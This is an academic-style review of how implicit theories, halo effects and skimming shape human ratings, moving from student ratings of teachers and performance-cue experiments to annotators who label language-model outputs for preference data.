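In 1976 Whitely and Doyle had one sample of students rate teaching performance on a questionnaire, and another sort the questionnaire's 26 teaching characteristics into categories. They used factor analysis to find which characteristics tended to go together in each set of data, and the two sets of groups matched. According to Kishor (1995), in *The Effect of Implicit Theories on Raters' Inference in Performance Judgment*, Whitely and Doyle attributed the match to an implicit theory of teaching that college students share. The students who did the sorting weren't rating anyone, so their categories came from their general ideas about teaching.

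Eden and Leviatan (1975) asked people to describe a leader they had never met, and the descriptions had the same factors as ratings of leaders people knew. Hansbrough and colleagues (2015) cite this and similar results as a sign that ratings of leaders may reflect followers' beliefs instead of leaders' behaviour.

A match of this kind doesn't show that anyone is wrong, since the students' shared beliefs about teaching may be correct.

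Shweder and D'Andrade's systematic distortion hypothesis is a stronger claim about ratings from memory. They argue that raters recall similar qualities as having occurred together, whether or not they did. To test this, researchers need three figures for every pair of qualities: how similar people judge the two to be, how strongly ratings of them correlate, and how strongly the recorded behaviours correlate. The table gives invented figures for four qualities of a teacher.

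| Pair of qualities | Judged similarity | Correlation in ratings | Correlation in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, organised | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Clear, friendly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clear, prompt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Organised, friendly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Organised, prompt | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Friendly, prompt | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Across the six pairs, the ratings correlate .99 with judged similarity and .21 with the records, so a researcher would conclude that these raters followed their beliefs. Shweder and D'Andrade repeatedly found this pattern in ratings made from memory. However, the conclusion depends on how accurate the records are, and the person keeping them is also making a kind of rating.

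Cooper's idea that an implicit theory can make raters more accurate has some support. Murphy and Balzer found in 1986 that ratings made after a day's delay were more strongly correlated across dimensions than immediate ratings, and more accurate on two standard measures. They suggested that raters whose memories had faded were relying on beliefs that happened to be right.

All of this research is about raters' memory of behaviour they observed, so it doesn't directly cover guesses about pages they never read.

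### The dispute over synonyms

Cadwell and Jenkins (1985) offered a simpler explanation of the match between ratings and beliefs. Questionnaires often contain items that mean nearly the same thing, so a student who agrees that a teacher "explains clearly" can hardly deny that the teacher "is easy to follow", and will also sort the two items into one category. On this account, the factors come from the wording and may not reflect how an instructor's behaviours go together.

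Herbert Marsh, who developed a widely used questionnaire for rating university teachers, defended student ratings in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (Marsh, 1984). He concluded from a broad survey of research that class-average ratings are reliable and distinguish several dimensions of teaching. His questionnaire often yields the same nine factors in different settings. Marsh and Groves added in 1987 that teachers' ratings of themselves produce much the same factors as their students' ratings, and took this as evidence against the argument from synonyms.

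Kishor objected that matching factors show that two groups order things similarly, not that they agree on the level of any quality. He also doubted that teachers' ratings of themselves are independent of their students' ratings. One could add that teachers and students speak the same language and have sat in the same kind of classroom, so they may well share the synonyms and the beliefs.

Reliable class averages don't rule out an implicit theory either, because averaging doesn't remove a belief that every student holds. Finding nine separate factors is evidence against the simplest halo effect, in which students form one general opinion and repeat it for every item. But students might hold a more detailed implicit theory, for example that organised teachers are clear and friendly teachers are fair, without believing that organised teachers are friendly.

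The participants in this dispute had no record of what the teachers did. Leadership researchers are still having a similar argument. A 2022 conference debate, *Do Leadership Questionnaires Say More About Followers Than Leaders?* (Lord, Hansbrough and colleagues), started from the premise that the validity of followers' reports remains controversial.

### An experiment with missing information

Nand Kishor, of the University of British Columbia, asked students to rate things they had no way of knowing. He wrote a paragraph about an imaginary Professor P, who teaches research methods. P sets weekly assignments and returns them with several comments, gives many examples and regularly uses the chalkboard and overhead projector. P summarises the key ideas at the end of each class but doesn't present the objectives at the start. A few students fail the final test. P follows the course outline quite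 rigidly and always completes the syllabus.

Students then rated P on ten items, from 1 (poor) to 6 (excellent). The paragraph contained information relevant to four of the items. It was supposed to contain none for the other six, three of which were about personality and three about behaviour. Two people checked the paragraph against the items, Kishor revised it, and two others checked it again. Kishor didn't tell the students that anything was missing, and they could leave items blank.

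Of the 222 students who took part, he excluded three who had given more than one rating on some items. The remaining 219 left 2 percent of the ratings blank, in no consistent pattern.

| Item | Relevant information in the paragraph | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of presentation | yes | 3.65 | 1.07 |
| Feedback on learning | yes | 3.23 | 1.14 |
| Use of class time | yes | 3.86 | 0.78 |
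| Assessment technique | yes | 4.37 | 0.89 |
| Enthusiasm | no | 3.90 | 1.02 |
| Leadership ability | no | 3.68 | 1.30 |
| Dependability | no | 3.14 | 1.19 |
| Interaction with students | no | 3.02 | 1.48 |
| Command of subject matter | no | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Attention to individual differences | no | 3.55 | 1.17 |

The most useful result is that the questionnaires were nearly complete. Almost all the students rated a professor's command of the subject after reading a paragraph that contained no information about it. We can't tell how seriously they meant these ratings, because the form had no "don't know" box and people are used to filling in forms. A student with no opinion would probably have picked 3 or 4, the two middle ratings on the six-point scale, and all six averages for the items without information lie between them. But many students must have chosen something more definite, because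 the standard deviations for these items range from 1.01 to 1.48 and could not exceed about 0.5 if everyone had picked 3 or 4.

Kishor also wanted to know how they arrived at their ratings. His hypothesis was that students read about P's behaviour, infer what sort of person P is, and from that infer the behaviour they weren't told about. He wrote this as a chain between three constructs, which he estimated from the items:

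$$T = \gamma A + \zeta_1, \qquad I = \beta T + \zeta_2$$

Here $A$ is the behaviour in the paragraph as students rated it, $T$ the implied traits, $I$ the inferred behaviour, and the two $\zeta$ terms are what the chain leaves unexplained. His estimates of $\gamma$ (0.578) and $\beta$ (0.746) were both statistically significant. His model had a $\chi^2$ of 37.11, against 48.47 for a rival model in which students infer the missing behaviour directly from the behaviour in the paragraph (a lower value means a closer fit). He concluded that implicit theories had caused and biased the students' inferences.

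### How far the experiment supports its conclusion

Calling the ratings "biased" goes too far. Professor P doesn't exist, so the students can't be wrong about P's command of the subject. No comparison group read a complete description, so we don't know how the ratings would change if students learned the rest. Some of the inferences also look reasonable. Someone who always completes the syllabus is probably dependable, and a professor who writes several comments on weekly papers is paying students some attention. The paragraph about P may therefore have contained more relevant information than the checkers thought.

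The path estimates can't show that students share an implicit theory. All 219 students read the same paragraph, so the correlations come entirely from differences between students. If they had all held exactly the same theory and used the scale in the same way, their ratings would have been identical and there would have been no correlations to analyse. Differences in generosity would also produce positive paths by themselves, because a generous student gives higher marks for everything.

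The standard deviations of the ratings average 0.97 for the four items with information and 1.20 for the six without, so students agreed less about what they had to guess. For interaction with students, the standard deviation is 1.48, compared with 1.71 for ratings picked at random from 1 to 6, so the students had little shared belief about that item. On command of subject matter, they agreed about as well as they did on clarity.

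The path estimates are also larger than the correlations they imply between individual ratings. Multiplying the two estimates gives a correlation of 0.43 between the constructs for the described and the inferred behaviour. Each item's loading, which is its correlation with its construct, was modest, at .603 for clarity and .482 for command of the subject. The model therefore implies a correlation of only about .13 between ratings of clarity and of command (0.603 × 0.43 × 0.482). Kishor states that the constructs accounted for 76.4 percent of the variance in the ten items, but the squared loadings average 17 percent. The larger figure may be an overall index from the software.

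Ratings of the three inferred behaviours are at most weakly correlated with one another. The correlations range from −.02 to .17 if the rows of the published correlation table follow the numbering of the questionnaire, and from .14 to .27 if they follow the order in which the items appear above. The second reading seems more likely, because the loadings imply correlations of .16 to .21. Even at a correlation of .27, one rating accounts for only 7 percent of the variance in another.

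Kishor's comparison of the models also has problems. He reports a difference test with one degree of freedom between his model and its rival. Such a test requires one model to be a restricted version of the other, which is impossible here because he gives both 34 degrees of freedom. His model does have the lower $\chi^2$ with the same number of parameters, which counts in its favour. But the rival's fit was borderline (p = .05), so he overstates the case when he writes that it failed by every criterion.

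He also compared his model with one in which all three constructs correlate freely. His chain replaces three correlations with two paths, which by the usual count saves one parameter, but he reports a difference of two degrees of freedom. The difference in $\chi^2$ was 5.81, which is not significant with two degrees of freedom (p = .055) but is with one (p = .016). If one is correct, the chain fits significantly worse than the free model, which would suggest that students also infer some behaviour without thinking about personality first.

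The mechanism makes little difference for preference labels, since the visible part affects how raters judge the hidden part either way. The experiment gives good evidence that people will answer questions about things they haven't been told, and some evidence that their answers depend on their impression of what they have been told. No one seems to have replicated it directly, with or without a comparison group.

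### Telling raters that a group did well

A performance cue is information about how well a group or leader did, which the experimenter usually makes up. In research on performance cues, unlike in the Professor P experiment, the experimenters know what actually happened and vary what raters believe.

Barry Staw ran the first such experiment in 1975. Sixty undergraduates worked in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour, and Staw told them they had done quite well or not too well, regardless of how they had done. Their later descriptions of their groups matched what he had told them. He got the same result from 60 other students who had only read and listened to an account of a group at work. Staw was criticising organisational research. If people describe successful groups as cohesive because they know the groups succeeded, a survey's correlation between cohesion and success may show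 only what people believe about success.

Thirty years later, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005) combined 43 independent results from 28 studies with 4,013 participants. Raters given a positive cue gave more favourable ratings than those given a negative one, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.77). If ratings follow a normal distribution, a random rater with a positive cue gives a higher rating than a random rater with a negative cue about 68 percent of the time. Moody excluded nine other studies that met her criteria, mostly because they lacked the necessary statistics. All the raters were undergraduates in laboratories.

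The effect was larger for general evaluations (0.98 standard deviations) than for reports of specific behaviour (0.52). It did not depend on raters knowing the outcome while they watched. The effect averaged 0.77 when the cue came after the video and 0.55 when it came before, and the difference was not significant. A cue given after the video can't affect what raters noticed while watching, so they must have used it when recalling or rating.

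In some of the studies, raters marked which behaviours on a list had occurred, and the list included some that had not. If the cue had only improved raters' memory for behaviour that fits it, they would have recognised more of the real behaviours without marking more of the false ones. Moody found nearly the same effect on both, at 0.48 and 0.50, which suggests a response bias, meaning that raters become readier to say yes to anything that fits their impression. Martell and Willis (1993) had posed the same choice between memory and response bias in *Effects of Observers' Performance Expectations on Behavior Ratings of Work Groups*. The false recognitions are also plain errors, because the recording shows that the behaviour never took place.

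Students who were told that a group did well may have rated it highly out of politeness, because the experimenter seemed to expect good ratings. *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect* (Martell, Guzzo and Willis, 1995) addressed this problem by giving no cue. Participants watched a work group, formed their own opinions, and then completed both general evaluations and ratings of behaviour. The researchers concluded that the effect is not an artefact and probably comes from a systematic response bias. However, this design gave up random assignment. Someone who happened to notice more good behaviour would have both a better opinion of the group and more good behaviour to report, without any bias. The two kinds of experiment have different weaknesses, so together they provide stronger evidence than either does alone.

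The size of the bias appears to depend on how much the raters had seen. Moody mentions a 1977 study in which people showed a significant bias after observing no behaviour at all, and two others in which the effect was very small because the material was full of relevant behaviour. One would expect this if people use the cue to fill gaps. However, these were separate studies and may have differed in other ways.

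A halo effect can also carry over from one piece of work to another. Malouff and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned psychology lecturers and teaching assistants to grade either a good or a poor oral presentation by a student, then had them grade an unrelated piece of writing by the same student. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing higher grades, even though they were used to marking students' work and had the writing in front of them. In the field study *Effect of Implicit Leadership Theories on Performance Appraisal*, nineteen US Army squad leaders rated officer trainees after seven weeks of training. Their ratings depended on the trainees' performance, but also on whether the trainees were in combat or non-combat specialties and how they had entered the officer corps. The influence of specialty and entry route could come from stereotypes or from real differences that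 the measure of performance missed.

### Raters with common and with unusual theories

Performance cues shift most people's ratings in the same direction, since nearly everyone expects a successful group to have worked well together. Beliefs about more specific qualities may vary more. Hauenstein and Alexander (1991), in *Rating ability in performance judgments*, distinguished raters with a normative implicit theory, who see the links between work behaviours as most others do, from raters with an idiosyncratic one. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, a thesis that Hauenstein supervised, reports their conclusion that the two kinds of rater process information about performance differently.

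An idiosyncratic rater can differ from the norm in threshold for making an inference or in sensitivity. A rater with an unusual threshold may systematically over- or underestimate how well people perform the important behaviours. Sensitivity is how closely a rater's inferences follow the usual links between behaviours. For the tenancy answers, a rater with a low threshold would think that most hidden parts are sound, while one with low sensitivity would not connect a confident opening with soundness the way other raters do.

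Stamoulis used the distinction to predict whom frame-of-reference training would help. In this training, raters practise on examples and learn the correct rating for each. If it works by teaching a common standard, it should help idiosyncratic raters and do little for normative raters, who already have that standard. The training improved accuracy, but he did not find the predicted difference between the two groups. Either normative raters also had something to learn, or the method of sorting raters was too crude. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that they can sort raters by their theories and correct only the idiosyncratic raters.

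Another problem is that "normative" accuracy means agreement with other people, who may be wrong. The original proposal for frame-of-reference training takes its correct ratings from normative data, meaning what workers and supervisors generally think of each example. By this standard, a common mistake counts as accuracy, and a rater who avoids it gets a worse score. A project that drops annotators for disagreeing with the majority runs the same risk. If most annotators wrongly trust confident openings, the project will drop some of those who don't.

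Raters' judgments may also fall between one shared theory and pure idiosyncrasy. *Rater-based assessments as social judgments*, a review of how people form impressions, concludes that raters consistently arrive at one of a few possible interpretations of each person. If annotators do the same, their disagreements would cluster, and a single average would describe none of the clusters well.

### Letting raters decline

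Kishor proposed adding a "cannot rate" option to every item on a questionnaire. Students who had no information about an item could then choose that option, and the remaining ratings would reflect students' implicit theories less. He acknowledged that the missing ratings would complicate the analysis, and he did not test the idea.

Some methods of training raters rest on a similar principle. In source monitoring, raters report only behaviour they can recall in vivid detail and leave out what merely feels familiar. Evans (2002), in *Using a source monitoring technique to reduce the effects of performance expectations*, tested it on 223 people who had received good or bad news about a work group. According to Moody, raters trained in a later version by Martell and Evans (2005) were less biased, and in some cases not biased at all. A rater who never saw the relevant behaviour would have to give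 no answer under this method.

Comparisons of model outputs sometimes let raters decline to choose, as with the "can't compare" button that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors. Whether this option reduces distortion depends on who uses it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters firmly believe that confident answers are sound, and the other 40 have no idea and choose at random. If everyone must choose, about 80 pick the confident answer. If the 40 decline instead and the developers leave them out, the confident answer's share rises from 80 to 100 percent, and a reward model fitted to these labels learns a larger gap between the two answers' scores.

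Sanrey and colleagues (2021) asked 25 teachers to predict, question by question, how 199 pupils would do on standardised tests. The teachers predicted more uniform results for each pupil than the pupil actually achieved, which is a halo effect measured against known scores. In a second study, with 20 teachers and 180 pupils, the effect was stronger when teachers were more certain of their predictions. If annotators resemble these teachers, those who decline to rate will tend to be the ones with the weaker halo effect.

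The option is still worth having if developers count how often raters use it. In the example, developers would learn from the 40 percent figure that many raters didn't see enough text to judge, which they couldn't learn from forced choices. They could then show those pairs in full. They still wouldn't detect the mistake of the other 60 percent, who would see no reason to use the option.

### From people to pairs of answers

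A preference label is a general evaluation, and cues moved general evaluations almost twice as far as reports of specific behaviour. Cues also seem to affect raters about as much when they read an account of a performance as when they watch a video. In Moody's review, the effect was 0.63 standard deviations for written accounts and 0.69 for videos, although only four of the studies used writing.

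When raters compare two answers, however, only the difference between them counts. A rater who assumes every hidden part is good therefore favours neither answer, and nor does one who gives every hidden part a noncommittal 3. Much of what the students wrote about Professor P could reflect this sort of uniform assumption. The expected quality of the hidden part affects a preference only if it changes with the visible part, and an experiment with one paragraph can't measure that change. The performance-cue experiments do measure it, but they compare groups of people who each judged one version. It is unknown how large the effect would be if a rater saw both versions side by side, since the contrast might enlarge it or make the rater suspicious of it.

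A questionnaire may also prompt the inferences it records. Students who had to rate P's command of the subject had to form some opinion of it, but an annotator choosing between two answers may never consider the hidden part. In that case, an implicit theory would not affect the annotator's choice, even if the annotator would readily state one when asked.

The psychological theory is about people, whose traits last, so a professor who is organised in October is likely to be organised in March. Readers may assume the same of a text's author and expect a careful first page to mean a careful last one. Whether they expect this consistency from a language model, which can write a precise opening and then cite a repealed statute, depends on what they believe about such systems. Raters with long experience of models may believe different things from newcomers, and only experiments with model outputs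 can show which beliefs raters rely on.

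## How much of a response annotators see and read

Raters can use an implicit theory to fill in part of an answer only if they skip that part or are never shown it. For chat replies of ordinary length, the most detailed record of what raters read is PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. Three people compared each of 1,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of a public preference dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The interface blurred all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer, so people had to move the mouse along the lines to read, and the software recorded which words they uncovered and for how long.

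The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and paid each of them $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The instructions told them to read the dialogue and both responses carefully.

### What the mouse records contain

In a study by De Langis and colleagues, participants stopped on an average of 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompt. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped increasingly more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. The researchers conclude that annotators often decide before they finish reading.

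Participants also went back to the prompt or one of the responses in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%.

Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers are equally common, this means two annotators choose the same response about 63% of the time. Participants matched the original dataset's label 59% of the time.

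### What counts as an unread word

Annotators may have read some of the 45% of words counted as not covered. A word counts as covered only if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and people pass over words like "a" and "the" faster than that. The way someone moves the mouse also affects the count. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, which introduced the method, describes readers who sometimes stop on individual words and sometimes move more steadily over the text. If a reader moves the pointer at a steady 30 characters a second, a five-letter word gets 167 milliseconds and counts as covered, while a four-letter word gets 133 and does not. If the reader speeds up to 32 characters a second, five-letter words no longer count either, even though the pointer still passes over every line.

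Eye tracking offers a rough comparison. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), 24 people rated pairs of responses in a laboratory. The responses averaged only 58 words, and the omission rate was 0.51. In eye tracking, that term normally means the share of words on which the eye never rests, so coverage of 55% is compatible with ordinary reading. The rise in skipping towards the end is better evidence that raters did not finish reading, because short words, which readers often skip, are presumably about as common there as at the beginning.

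The counts of skipped words, 16 for the chosen response and 22 for the rejected one, are harder to interpret. Responses averaged about 136 words, so the 45% not covered would be about 61 words. "Skipped" must therefore mean something narrower than "not covered", but de Langis and colleagues don't define it. If it means words that the pointer never reached, annotators missed roughly a tenth of the chosen response and a sixth of the rejected one.

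The interface may have changed how people read. In a pilot, some participants complained the mouse slowed them down, while others felt the small window helped them concentrate. Slower reading would make people give up sooner than on a normal screen, while better concentration would keep them reading longer, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

A larger limit is that De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items and no response in the study exceeded 338 words, so the results are weak evidence about how people read two pages of legal advice. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, offer some evidence on how reading changes with length. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk questioned chat models about topics of their choice while webcams tracked their gaze. They gave the early part of a response more attention than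 the rest, and the longer the response, the more of their time they spent on its early part. Some barely read the response. Webcams are too imprecise to show which words people read, but the broad pattern matches PreferRead. The study may even understate how little people read, because the researchers had already removed 24 of 83 workers after checking how much text they viewed and how well they summarised the conversation.

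Professional annotators seem to skim as well, judging by their time per item. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professionals judge pairs from the same Anthropic dataset. The median time was 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness, not counting long pauses, although the annotators had to explain their choices afterwards. A PreferRead item averages 356 words including the prompt, and reading that in 47 seconds would mean reading about 450 words a minute. This is only a rough indication, because the items in the two studies may differ in length.

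### Skipping before and after the decision

De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators recognise the weaker response early and see no need to finish it, which would mean they decide before they skip. But an annotator might also stop reading because they are tired, or because the pay is the same either way, and then choose the response they know more about. The mouse records show when an annotator clicked on an answer but not when they decided, so they can't distinguish these cases.

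Part of the difference between chosen and rejected responses may arise after the decision. The researchers total the time spent on each word across all visits, and people went back to their chosen response more often than to the rejected one. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which the researchers interpret as a final check. Words that someone first stops on during this check presumably no longer count as skipped. The six-word gap could therefore appear even if people had read equally far into both responses before deciding. The data are public, so anyone could remove this effect by counting only first visits.

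Chang and colleagues also found that people tended to prefer a response when they had read further into it, which they attribute to people finishing what they like. In the laboratory study, participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses. This doesn't directly contradict the first finding, because "rejected" refers to the original dataset's labels, not the participants' own choices.

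Annotators who settle on a label halfway through a response have judged only part of it, whether they got tired and then chose a label or chose a label and then stopped reading. The order matters more for the remedy. Better pay might help an annotator who stops from tiredness, but one who stops because the answer seems obvious needs some other reason to read on.

### Agreement between people who skim

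De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who chose the same response with pairs who did not.

| Measure | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between prompt and responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The difference in coverage is not significant (p = .68), and the researchers take this as a sign that skimming need not harm annotation quality. They acknowledge that annotators who skip the later text may sometimes miss relevant information.

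The inference works only if agreement measures quality, but annotators can also agree because they share an unstated assumption about what a good answer looks like. Suppose half the annotators read everything and choose the better answer 75% of the time. The other half read only the openings and choose the answer that starts more confidently, also 75% of the time. The answer that starts more confidently is the better one in half of all pairs.

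Two full readers then agree in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²), and so do two skimmers. Each group on its own would have an alpha of 0.25, the same as in PreferRead. But the full readers are right 75% of the time and the skimmers only 50%, which is chance level. Comparing coverage would not reveal this difference in accuracy, because skimmers are equally common among the annotators who agree and those who disagree.

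Pairs of one full reader and one skimmer would reveal the effect of skimming, since they agree only 50% of the time. Researchers could use PreferRead to check whether annotators who read similar amounts of a response agree more often than those who read different amounts. If they do, people who skim judge differently from people who don't, though this would not show which group is right.

The overlap in the table is the number of words both annotators focused on, divided by the number that at least one of them focused on. Even annotators who agreed had focused mostly on different words. Perhaps the better response was better throughout, so that any part of it was enough to judge by, or the annotators shared an expectation that hardly depended on the details.

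De Langis and colleagues may still be right about the responses they studied. The first two sentences of a short chat reply can show whether the model understood the question, and an annotator who stops there may lose nothing, but the data don't show how often this happens.

Projects that use agreement to filter their data face the same difficulty. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with three to five annotators per sample, the researchers dropped a sample if even its three closest ratings differed by more than two points, partly because such disagreement suggests annotators missed something important. The filter removes samples where only some annotators missed it, but keeps those where everyone did.

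### What raters see of reports and agent runs

For longer outputs, the documentation is mostly annotation guidelines and interface descriptions. These show how much raters could have seen, which is an upper limit on how much they read.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has some of the most explicit guidelines on how to read responses. Sixteen annotators with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. The guidelines describe choosing after skimming the first few paragraphs as a common failure. Annotators must instead write down what the query requires, read each report in full, re-read the two side by side, and only then choose. They should spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flag any pair that took less than three minutes.

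At 250 words a minute, an annotator can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes. The procedure involves reading everything twice, so that is enough time for two reports of about 940 words each, but reports of this kind are often longer. At the same speed, the three-minute limit corresponds to 750 words for both reports together, so only the most hurried annotators fall below it.

The annotators saw the finished reports with their citations, but the interface did not show the searches behind them. They were supposed to check whether the citations supported the claims. Without opening the sources, they could not tell whether a system had read what it cited.

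Showing the intermediate steps only partly solves this, because someone has to decide what a step contains. On the platform described in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), each agent's designers decide. One agent, GPT Researcher, ranked highest for its final reports but received the lowest share of upvotes for its steps. The researchers attribute the low share to its step messages, which were often abstract or minimal. The step ratings therefore partly measured how much the designers had chosen to display.

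Other projects show raters the whole run. Annotators for *Just Do It!?* (2025), an evaluation of agents that operate a computer, could go through every step with its reasoning, action and screenshot. Annotators for *RideWay* (2026) had the full transcripts of two successful runs of the same task and compared them for efficiency. The researchers withheld the number of turns and tool calls, so annotators had to notice wasted steps by reading.

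Raters who see a complete output may still notice different things. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science received the complete histories of failed agent runs and marked the step they thought had caused each failure. When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Finding a fault is a different task from choosing between two outputs, and a failure may have more than one defensible cause. Still, these students were told to search for a fault, and annotators who only have to pick the better output have less reason to look that closely.

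All of these are research datasets and benchmarks. We can't tell from them what large developers show the raters who label their commercial models' outputs, or whether those raters see the models' hidden reasoning.

### Comprehension questions as a remedy

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking annotators comprehension questions about the later text to encourage them to finish reading both responses. They did not test this, and whether it works would depend on the questions.

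Questions that check whether annotators have read a whole response must not be answerable from its opening. Asked whether a legal answer ends by recommending a solicitor, many people would say yes without looking, and they would often be right. They would pass by relying on the same assumptions about how such answers end that the check was meant to make unnecessary. Designers could try each question on people who have seen only the opening, and keep it if they do no better than chance.

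Asking a question before annotators choose draws their attention to one passage and may lead them to give it too much weight. If the question comes afterwards, it can't affect that choice, and annotators who know that one may follow still have a reason to read to the end. Asking about a random sample of pairs would then be enough, which keeps the cost down. The interface should hide the responses once the question appears, because otherwise annotators can search them for the answer.

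Even a well-designed question tests only whether an annotator read the text. In the tenancy example, an annotator could correctly name the statute cited on the second page without knowing that parliament had repealed it. Because of the halo effect, an annotator who already favours one response may also read the rest of it generously.

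## Experiments on what sways raters of model outputs

A rater can read every word of an answer and still have to guess whether it is right. In the tenancy example, the rater would miss the repealed statute if it appeared on the second page, which they never see, but they could also miss the error in the first sentence if they didn't look the statute up.

Whether part of an answer is hidden or visible but unchecked, the rater relies on an implicit theory, for instance that people who sound sure of the law know it. But a rater who can see the text can still notice something wrong with it, and could check it given time and a reason to. Experiments on visible but unchecked text therefore measure raters' knowledge and effort as well as their beliefs. The two cases also need different remedies, because showing more of the answer doesn't help a rater who doesn't check what is already on the screen.

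Most experiments with model outputs are about how raters judge quality they haven't checked. These experiments are good evidence of which cues raters trust, but only indirect evidence of how raters judge text they never saw.

### Tone and length as signs of accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters trust a confident tone. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively, like someone who knew the topic well, or cautiously, like someone who didn't. Other instructions called for long words and technical terms, or for language suited to a child. Separate raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

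Crowdworkers then marked each response for seven kinds of error. Because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Style of response | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, experts | Inconsistent with prompt, crowdworkers | Inconsistent with prompt, experts |
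|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the experts did in every style. They marked errors at 57% of the experts' rate in cautious responses but only 9% in assertive ones. They found fewer errors when responses were assertive, although the experts found more. Tone therefore distorted their judgments as well as losing information, because a rater who knew how little tone predicted accuracy here would have had no reason to trust the assertive responses more.

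The size of the distortion is less certain. The experts' percentages fit samples of only 48 to 60 responses per style (12.5% is 6 of 48, and 24.6% is 14 of 57), and chance could produce a gap that large. The assertive responses may have been no worse than the cautious ones, but they are unlikely to have had only a third as many errors, which is what the crowdworkers' marks imply. The experts were also the researchers, who acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims.

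Hosking and colleagues also expected complex language to mislead raters by making the writer seem knowledgeable. It had little effect on how often crowdworkers marked factual errors, which they did in 5.1% of simple responses and 4.4% of complex ones. Raters evidently don't treat every sign of expertise as a sign of accuracy, so researchers have to test each suspected bias separately.

Length may be another cue. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people talked to several language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants also rated their top response on seven qualities, including how "factual and informative" it was. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses.

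Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response and estimated how each one related to the perceived qualities. This can expose an implicit theory by identifying which visible features go with judgements of a less visible quality. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, with a standardised association of 0.09. The density of numbers and names, a feature designed to match this quality, had an association of only 0.01.

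The method identifies a cue that raters rely on but can't show that relying on it is a mistake. Nobody checked the facts in these responses, and the survey item combined accuracy with informativeness, which may well be higher in longer responses. To measure a distortion, researchers would also need to know how length relates to actual accuracy, as Hosking and colleagues did for tone.

### One fault colours the rest

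Hosking and colleagues also ran a test of the halo effect, although they included it mainly as an attention check. They showed some annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly rated these misplaced responses lower than the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though neither depends on the prompt and their instructions were to judge facts regardless of what the request said.

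Since the misplaced responses came from the same model, they should have contained about as many factual errors as its other responses. Annotators seem to have decided that a response was bad and then found it worse in other ways. This resembles the halo that Thorndike saw in officers' ratings, but here the comparison response is a better standard than an informed guess. An obvious fault in the visible part of an answer would plausibly also lower a rater's opinion of the hidden part, though these annotators had the whole text.

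The questions annotators answer also affect their overall scores. One group checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and another gave only the score. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. In the second group, a model's refusal to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A single preference label may therefore mostly reflect faults that are easy to see.

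Asking raters for their reasons does not solve this. In PRISM, participants reported how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these reasons closely followed the qualities participants perceived in the response (a standardised association of 0.55) but were almost unrelated to its length (0.045, before accounting for those perceptions). A participant who inferred accuracy from length could sincerely report choosing a response for its accuracy.

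Stated priorities have the same limitation. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 89 out of 100 on average. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to the text feature designed to match it. They found no clear relation, with an average effect across seven qualities of 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08).

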